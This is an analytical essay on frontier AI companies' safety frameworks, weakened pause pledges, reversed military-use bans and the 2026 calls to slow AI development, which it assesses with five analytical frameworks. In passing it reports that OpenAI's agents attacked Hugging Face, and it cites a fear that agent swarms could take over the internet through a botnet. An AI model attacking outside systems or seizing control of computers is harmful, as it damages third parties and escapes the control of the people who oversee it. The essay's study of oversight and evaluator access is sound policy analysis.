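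A company that dislikes bad publicity may pass some of these tests without caring about the norm. But breaking the norm would not bring bad publicity unless somebody held it. Analysts should therefore ask separately whether the people watching hold the norm and whether the company has accepted it.

### The spread of safety frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which checked them for nine elements:

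| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies explained how they would change their frameworks, but only eight said when they would halt development. METR checked only whether a framework included each element, so a vague promise counted as much as a firm one. METR also made the count before Anthropic and Meta, both among the eight, revised their frameworks in 2026.

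Imitation, professional ties and coercion all seem to have contributed to the spread of safety frameworks. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, as had the founder of METR. Since January 2026, California's law has required large developers to publish a framework.

Publishing a framework costs little, so the first test is more informative when the framework demands expensive safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which included filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) described the costs as reasonable, so this was only a mild test. Eight days before the activation, the company had narrowed the matching security standard. The threats it covered had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state,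 but the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), few employees could steal a model, and the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. This may be correct, but the timing suggests that Anthropic was fitting the rule to what it could achieve.

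Anthropic does better on justification. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several small breaches, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Its website still lists these breaches (Anthropic, 2026). A company that saw the policy only as advertising would have had little reason to report a three-day delay. However, Anthropic responded partly by loosening the rule, extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

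Companies that broke the Seoul promise have faced criticism, but the commitments provide for no penalty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count as frameworks for severe risks.

A company's actions beyond its legal duties are more useful evidence of a norm than its compliance. Meta kept its framework after Alexandr Wang took over its AI work in 2025 and published a second version the following April, but California required a framework by then, so this is weak evidence of a norm. Anthropic meets its legal duties in a separate document and has kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary one, revising it four times between April and July 2026.

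By 2025, publishing a framework had become a norm among the largest American developers but not Chinese ones, since none of the twelve companies that had published one was Chinese. Laws are now replacing the norm in the United States, which makes it hard to tell whether the companies have internalised it.

### The pause pledge at four companies

In Seoul, the signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The promise contained no exception based on what rivals did. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed it, but all four have since weakened their own pledges to pause.

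Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund explain that there was an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

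On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay only models that could dramatically accelerate research, and only in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet do the same.

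In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider" doing so, which is not a promise. This was the newest version that METR's *Published company policies* listed in November.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do, so a pause by one might make the world less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. One executive questioned unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, was that the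 old pledge gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold.

OpenAI's December 2023 framework required it to stop developing a model if the risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Version 2, from April 2025, requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development" of a critical model, as quoted by METR. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would already have raised the danger, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

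In May 2024 Google DeepMind planned to pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model approached a dangerous level of capability before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it recast its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. It argued that these measures would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. METR still found conditions for halting development in the September 2025 version of the policy, but a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute considered the pledge effectively void. They may both be right, since METR did not assess how strong the conditions were.

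On 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) promised that if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". In the matching sentence of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises only to "implement the measures outlined in Table 1". It also removed the reference to the Seoul commitments from that section. The change was only partly a retreat. Meta still writes that it would develop or deploy a dangerous model "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated", and it widened the definition of danger so that a model need only "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, rather than "uniquely enable" one. Meta announced the revision on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), explaining that protections had to keep pace with capability. The new framework's introduction gives no reason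 for deleting the promise to stop.

### Is a unilateral pause worth promising?

The index panel called these changes a "moving goalpost", and one reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board". The order of events only partly supports the reviewer's claim. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their safeguards depend on rivals about a year before Anthropic published version 3.0, so they can't have been copying that version, though they may have been copying the exception that Anthropic widened in October 2024. Meta published its revision six weeks after version 3.0. It may have been imitating Anthropic, or its revision may already have been under way.

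The panel's argument about incentives is stronger. If each developer may relax its safeguards whenever a rival does, one careless company can release all the others from their promises.

Anthropic's reply is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Whether this is right depends on how the rivals respond. Suppose four developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster is

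1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

If one developer stops and the other three continue as before, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 percent. But if the other three hurry to win its customers and each becomes 7 percent likely to cause one, the total rises to about 19.6 percent. In this example, the pause increases the total risk once each rival's risk exceeds about 6.6 percent. Anthropic's announcement gives no estimate of how much its rivals' risk would rise, and according to the policy, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

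Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, and prefer an open change to a promise that the company would not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they say a pause under the pledge would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report that finds unacceptable risk and still justifies a release would get less attention. They also say that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

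On the first test, Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had to go through with a pause. OpenAI's conduct is better evidence that some sense of obligation remains. When it paused some work on Astra in August 2026, its rules required stronger safeguards before that work could resume. Fear of lawsuits may explain much of the pause, but the weakened pledge still had some effect.

Anthropic justified its departure in detail, but it changed the rule instead of invoking the rule's exception. By the reasoning in the Nicaragua case, that weakens the rule. Williams and Freund give a good reason for avoiding the exception: using it would have tempted the company to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot.

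People who had relied on the pledge criticized Anthropic strongly. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but acknowledged that readers could easily have thought them binding. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments, but that breaking them openly showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. The punishment was slight, as Anthropic's overall score in the safety index fell by 0.01 and investors bought its shares in a record listing nine months later.

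No change in market position has yet tested Anthropic's new promise. If the company gained a clear lead with a model that could dramatically accelerate research, its policy would require it to delay until it had contained the risk or lost the lead.

The evidence suggests that a norm of pausing unilaterally began to emerge in 2023 and 2024 but never became established. Outsiders and some employees treated the pledge to pause as an obligation, but the companies soon added exceptions. A norm of pausing together may be replacing it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But they all want several companies in several countries to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. None has promised to go first, or defined what would trigger a pause or who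 would decide when it could end. A developer may make such an offer sincerely, or may make it expecting that the conditions will never be met.

### The reversal of bans on military use

The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military applications. The bans varied in breadth. Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons but explicitly allowed other military work, while OpenAI's usage policy barred all "military and warfare" uses.

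| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its general ban but keeps one on weapons | It wanted clearer rules that allowed some national security work |
| June 2024 | Anthropic allows exceptions for selected government agencies | Some government uses, such as intelligence analysis, were beneficial |
| November 2024 | Meta opens its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors | American security, and competition with China |
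| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons | Democracies should lead in AI, and companies should support them |

The companies had more to lose by keeping the bans once the Pentagon became a serious customer. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies mostly justified the change with a different norm, that developers should help democratic governments, which suggests they no longer felt bound by the old one.

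The reactions of others had also changed. In 2018, employee protests led Google to leave Project Maven and adopt its AI principles, but criticism in 2025 did not lead it to restore its weapons pledge. In 2026, the US government punished Anthropic for keeping two limits the Pentagon wanted it to drop.

Google's ban looks like a norm that the company later abandoned. It followed a costly decision, and Google kept it for almost seven years. There is much less evidence that the bans at OpenAI and Meta were ever norms, because neither company had given up much military business to keep them. U.S. officials accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai of supporting China's armed forces, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. Their denials don't show that they share a norm against military work, because a company could lose access to American chips and customers if people believed the accusation.

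A narrower norm may be emerging against mass domestic surveillance and weapons that operate without human control. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business to keep these limits. The Institute also describes an interview in which Amodei answered questions about a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children. He did not know how the military had used Claude, but argued that the use didn't violate the company's "red lines" because a human had made the final decision. In making this defence, he was appealing to the narrower norm. Other developers have not clearly accepted it. If a second developer turned down a Pentagon contract over the same two limits, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared norm.

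## One episode assessed with five frameworks

In the second half of 2026, employees and then leaders of the frontier developers called for slower AI development. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes interpretations of their motives ranging from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock listing to sincere worry accompanied by a plan that was far too weak. Each of the five frameworks can explain the episode, but an analyst would look at different facts depending on the framework. An analyst can compare the frameworks by working out what each would have predicted at the end of September and checking those predictions against what the companies had done by 4 December.

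### The calls to slow down, July to September

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that chief executives and chief scientists were among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. Fortune (2026) suggested that the careful wording might reflect the regulatory climate. The government had recently made Anthropic suspend two models and OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

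The day after the letter came out, Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took the letter's title as his own goal. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. By pacing he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe, not halting training. He proposed three steps:

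1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify them.

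Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman called it "a great idea, and we will do the same", Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported. Musk also agreed, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together and mentioning that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

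On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of its four promises requires a company to slow down. Zuckerberg welcomed it as "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

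### What the companies had done by early December

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave evaluators access after disputes about what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

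OpenAI had already tried out a more restricted arrangement in the summer, which Soni and Mehraj, in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, describe. The terms improved afterwards at both companies:

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 21 July, before the pledges | Announced 15 October | Agreement of 16 November |
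| Evaluators | Two, for three weeks | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort on site | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and records, and researchers who can explain them |
| Publication | A broad summary, with no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed | Anthropic can remove narrow kinds of information but not veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute the removals | OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |

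Anthropic does not treat all evaluators alike. The biosecurity group SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues their access falls short of what Altman promised. For example, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

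In October, OpenAI also dismissed three employees. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it remained committed to outside assessors.

There is less evidence that anyone slowed down. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei, adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until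 it got better at detecting misuse. Anthropic had also imposed a 14-day ban on using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to help develop future models, except in safety work.

Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents with its own agents and had ended by 1 October. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It is hard to describe these releases as slowing down, though they don't show that Google skipped any safety tests.

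### Relative power

An analyst who sees the episode as a contest for power first asks who was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. If every developer slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

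*Dario's Treebeard Problem* points out that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, which counts against this reading. But those arguments were for regulation, not a slowdown, so they only partly answer it. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was behind. His two reasons for changing his mind date from 2026, so either a real change in the danger or a change in Anthropic's position would have led to the same essay.

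Self-interest can explain the other companies' statements just as easily. Google's Demis Hassabis supported the plan, and Google would gain if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down. Zuckerberg opposed a joint slowdown, and a company that is behind has to move fast to catch up. Altman had reason to welcome anything that presented the Hugging Face attack as an industry-wide problem. Since self-interest can explain both support and opposition, an analyst has to test it with a prediction about what companies will do. The obvious prediction is that the leader will not slow down before its rivals do. Anthropic's delay contradicts that prediction if the company could have started training in November.

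### Assurance

The employees' letter is the best evidence for treating the episode as an assurance problem. The Decoder summarised the letter as arguing that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, but the letter's argument fits an assurance game just as well. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. Without them, neither Amodei at Anthropic nor Altman at OpenAI could know whether the other's company had slowed down.

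Musk's alternative of continuing research but withholding the results from the public would create the secrecy that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic's hold on releases has the same drawback, unless its evaluators can tell outsiders what the company is doing during the hold.

This reading takes the companies' aims as given, so it leaves out the stock listings and the dispute over who should decide the pace. Trump's refusal matters here only because he could have enforced a limit on everyone. The reading predicts that once an evaluator confirms Anthropic's delay, at least one rival will delay a comparable training run.

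Nobody can test this prediction yet. Anthropic announced the delay only on 30 November, and METR had not publicly confirmed it. Google's releases came before the announcement, so they were not a response to it. Even if Google had known about the delay, its releases would not refute the prediction, because a trailing company may race only until it catches up.

### Signals

An analyst of signals asks what each company gave up. All six companies signed the accord, including Meta, whose chief executive had just argued against a joint slowdown. Signing required them to give up little, so it is weak evidence of any company's sincerity. Altman's pledge on 12 September required only slightly more, since it had no date or terms.

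Letting evaluators in is riskier, because they may publish something embarrassing or take secrets to a rival. The reported talks included proposals to have employees watch the evaluators work and to bar the evaluators from working at another company at the same time. Anthropic's six-week delay is potentially the biggest sacrifice. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. But Anthropic could recover some of the money, though not the time, by using the idle chips to serve customers.

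This framework predicts that companies will make promises while nothing is required of them, then narrow those promises when they have to write them into contracts. Both companies have done this. Anthropic excluded model architecture, and OpenAI gave its assessors only what each assessment needed. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, and Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

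A sincere company with valuable secrets would also have narrowed its promise, so the prediction's success is better evidence of how easy the original statements were to make than of anyone's motives. An analyst who looks only at what companies give up also leaves out whether the inspections made any model safer.

### A norm in the making

Norms of letting in outside evaluators and of slowing down could both be emerging, but the evidence for the first is much stronger. Altman matched Amodei's promise within hours or days, and every signatory of the accord accepted some form of outside assessment. METR tried to define the norm more strictly by asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and to be open about what they withheld. When OpenAI offered less than employee-like access, Mowshowitz criticised it for breaking a promise, even though no law required the access.

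In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes how he thinks such practices spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice only because they want a job at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate its appeal and copy it.

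One of the four tests for a norm is whether a company justifies its departures from it, and OpenAI does poorly on this test. It presented the November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. A company that felt bound by the pledge would probably have explained the difference. Anthropic was more open about its limits, publishing the categories of information it withholds and the three levels of access it offers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But it also said it was already working with embedded evaluators, without conceding that their access was incomplete.

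An analyst who focuses on norms may overlook the government's part in spreading them. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that officials met the six companies on 3 December, and that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If the norm is spreading by itself, the analyst would expect a company that made no pledge in September to go beyond this agreement and give evaluators employee-like access. None of the other four signatories appears to have done so by early December.

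### Influence over regulation

The companies may also have been trying to shape the rules that will govern them, either by policing themselves to avoid a law or by seeking a law that would burden their competitors. These two explanations lead to different predictions.

The accord is the main evidence that the signatories wanted to avoid a law. It left them free to choose their own auditors and to meet and write the standards. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". An analyst using Dahl's test would still have to show that Trump would otherwise have regulated them, which seems unlikely given his opposition to a slowdown. If the signatories did want to avoid a law, they will cite the accord as a reason not to legislate.

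Anthropic called for stronger regulation both before and after signing the accord. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued for rules including compulsory outside tests for four kinds of risk and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder. On 30 November, two months after the signing, he proposed a federal law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limiting the pace of development. He also wanted to let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted to escape regulation would have little reason to ask for any of this.

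It is harder to rule out that Anthropic wants a law that hurts competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a small AI video company, told readers that regulating frontier developers would let the incumbents write the rules and "close the club" behind them. Such rules would not burden his company today, but they would make it more expensive for anyone to become a frontier developer. Amodei also wants Congress to bar new models from AI research for 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait. Anthropic may be unable to wait that long unless its rivals must too, or it may be asking for a limit that it expects Congress to reject.

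This reading leaves out what the companies changed internally. It can explain a delay as a demonstration for legislators, and Amodei does present his company's steps as showing that it believes in the principles he wants in law. But if every sacrifice counts as lobbying, no conduct could be evidence against the reading.

### Which predictions held up

| Reading | Facts it relies on | Facts it leaves out | Prediction | Result by 4 December |
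|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative power | Anthropic's lead and listing; chip controls on China | New dangers in 2026; earlier calls for regulation | The leader won't slow down before its rivals | Contradicted, if Anthropic's account is right |
| Assurance | The letter's argument; evaluators as a means of verification | The stock listings; who should set the pace | A rival delays training once an evaluator confirms Anthropic's delay | Not yet tested |
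| Signals | What each promise or delay cost | Whether the steps reduced any risk | Contracts give evaluators less than the pledges did | Borne out at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Norm | Altman's matching pledge; criticism of OpenAI | The government's deadlines | A company that made no pledge gives employee-like access | Not borne out so far |
| Influence over regulation | Self-policing under the accord; proposals for new laws | Changes inside the companies | Signatories cite the accord as a reason not to legislate | Contradicted for Anthropic, open for the others |

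An analyst who writes these predictions in December already knows some of the results, so a correct prediction deserves less credit than one published in September. Counting correct predictions is also a poor way to choose a reading, because it was much easier to predict that companies would bargain over access than that a competitor would delay a training run.

Several readings predict the same conduct. If companies care most about power, those that are behind will keep racing. Companies in an assurance game will also keep racing if they have no proof that a rival is holding back, so Google's releases fit both readings. A company guarding its lead would narrow evaluators' access to protect its secrets, but a company that had made a promise it could break without penalty would also narrow access. Even if all six signatories hire auditors by 31 December, that won't show that a norm has spread,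 because a company hoping to avoid a law would also meet the deadline.

### The judgement an analyst could defend

The calls to slow down have led to more outside inspection of two developers and probably to one delayed training run, but they have not led developers to cooperate on pace. An analyst can be highly confident that developers had not jointly slowed down by early December. Google kept releasing models, OpenAI had resumed training, and no company is known to have delayed anything in exchange for another's delay. Anthropic made a sacrifice that no other developer reciprocated, which does not meet the definition of cooperation.

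An analyst should be less confident that Anthropic's delay was voluntary. Training runs often start late because chips or data aren't ready, and a company could present such a delay as caution. Anthropic disclosed the delay only after it had begun, in the same month as its stock listing. But it gave a reason and a planned date, said it would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready, and had six METR evaluators in its offices who could contradict it. An analyst who starts at even odds, and thinks such an announcement is twice as likely from a company that chose to wait as from one that had to, would put the probability that the delay was voluntary at about two in three.

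All of the companies' motives remain uncertain. OpenAI may have paused to limit its liability. Meta may have been as cautious as Anthropic in delaying its model, or the model may not have been good enough to release. Musk's company has endorsed pacing but has not announced any slowdown of its own research.

Anthropic's internal training schedule from before it decided to wait is the missing evidence that would most change this judgement. If the chips, data and staff were ready in November, the company gave up time it could have used, which would count strongly against the power reading and give rivals a real concession to match. If they weren't ready until January, nobody slowed down voluntarily after the accord, and the main evidence that restraint involved a real sacrifice disappears. METR may already be able to see the schedule, and Anthropic has said it can't veto METR's findings about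 its practices.
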